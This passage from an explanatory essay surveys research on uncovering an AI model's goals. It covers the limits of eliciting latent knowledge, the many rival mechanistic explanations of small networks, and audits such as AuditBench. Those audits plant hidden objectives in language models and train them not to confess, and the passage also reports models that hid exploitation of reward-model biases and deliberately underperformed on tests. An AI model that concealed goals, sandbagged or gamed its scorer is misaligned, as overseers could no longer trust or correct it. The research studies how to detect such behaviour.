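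Asking the model about its goal does not avoid the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if developers give feedback only on behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, developers train an AI weather reporter to answer questions, but can't check whether the sun was shining. One possible model reports its best guess, while another reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. The two give the same answers wherever the developers judge correctly, which includes all of training. The theorem is about questions on the model's surroundings, but a question about its goal seems at least as hard to check.

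### Many explanations of one small network

An analyst who can look inside the controller can rule out some of these alternatives. A mechanistic explanation of a network consists of an algorithm and a mapping that specifies which parts of the network carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many such explanations pass the usual tests. They chose a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that they could check a very large number of candidates. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each case where one input is 1 and the other is 0.

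One search deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. It found 85 circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could be carrying them out. They tested each mapping from an algorithm to the network with interchange interventions, which means they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its activations with those from a second input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings that passed every time, including some for each algorithm.

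When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left many. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the difficulty for the manager. Apart from noise, XOR has four possible inputs, and every explanation gives the right output for all four. She has no reason to care which neurons compute it. Rival explanations matter to her when they predict different behaviour in a new situation, as "it computes deliveries" and "it computes approval" do. The counts don't measure how often that happens. Méloux and colleagues grant that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but they argue that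 anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers usually assume that a network stores each variable of the algorithm in its own linear subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allow any invertible map from activations to variables. They prove that, under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task then passes the interchange test perfectly on every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output.

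If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute any step of any algorithm from it. An analyst can then use the map to set activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. So if approval has always equalled deliveries, an analyst who can use any map could "find" either goal in the robot's controller.

The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on language models with random weights, which can't do it. The task was to finish sentences in which one person gives something to another. Nonlinear maps still passed 100 percent of the interchange tests, so the maps must have been performing the computation that the explanation attributed to the network.

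One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own ability did. The restriction shrinks one of the two sets in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's intersection theorem. But it needs a justification, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot give a formal one. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

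Testing on new cases is a more convincing safeguard. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear map failed. The warehouse analyst could fit her map on images of some supervisors and test it on images of others. Success would rule out maps that had only memorized the training cases, though it would not prove that the explanation is right.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several other replies. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. That is reasonable for steering, but it doesn't settle the last part of the manager's claim. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still leaves more than one candidate. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence. As with rewards, this helps only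 if the tests miss different errors. The same wrong explanations may pass a second interchange test on the same images, but watching the robot on a repaired floor could expose them.

### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by training an objective into a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, the model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that there were 52 biases to uncover, and that tens of hours of work did not guarantee success.

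AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI system as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and sometimes had an extra tool. It then submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them captured the behaviour.

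| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI system that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The steering vector hurt the audits because it often made models falsely report being misaligned, and the auditor followed these false leads. Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases. The auditor found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the best prompting tools.

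The auditor could also mislabel good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the auditor interpreted it as sycophancy.

The auditor had far more help than the manager would have. It was told that a specific behaviour had definitely been planted and that it should keep searching, and it was given a list of things that did not count. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The auditor also had ten guesses, so it could succeed with nine wrong answers. A success therefore shows that the auditor can name something the model does, but not that the model pursues nothing else. The benchmark also doesn't test trade-offs.

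Audits are harder when the model may have no hidden behaviour. In one audit described by Kocher and colleagues, two models deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three were ordinary, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells its AI auditor only that the model "may have had" one hidden behaviour, and accepts "none" as an answer. But it also tells the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak.

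Two other methods from 2026 use more information about the model. Kocher and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning, and list the words the training made more likely, even in unrelated text. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the list included words such as "cake". On a model with many planted biases, the list pointed to about a third of them. The list reveals a topic, but the auditor still has to work out what the model does with it. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually in ordinary training.

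*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to showing that a model uses the variable an auditor has named. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features that were most active on text about the planted subject, such as recommendations of the mousse. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of cases to none. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, which requires already knowing the objective.
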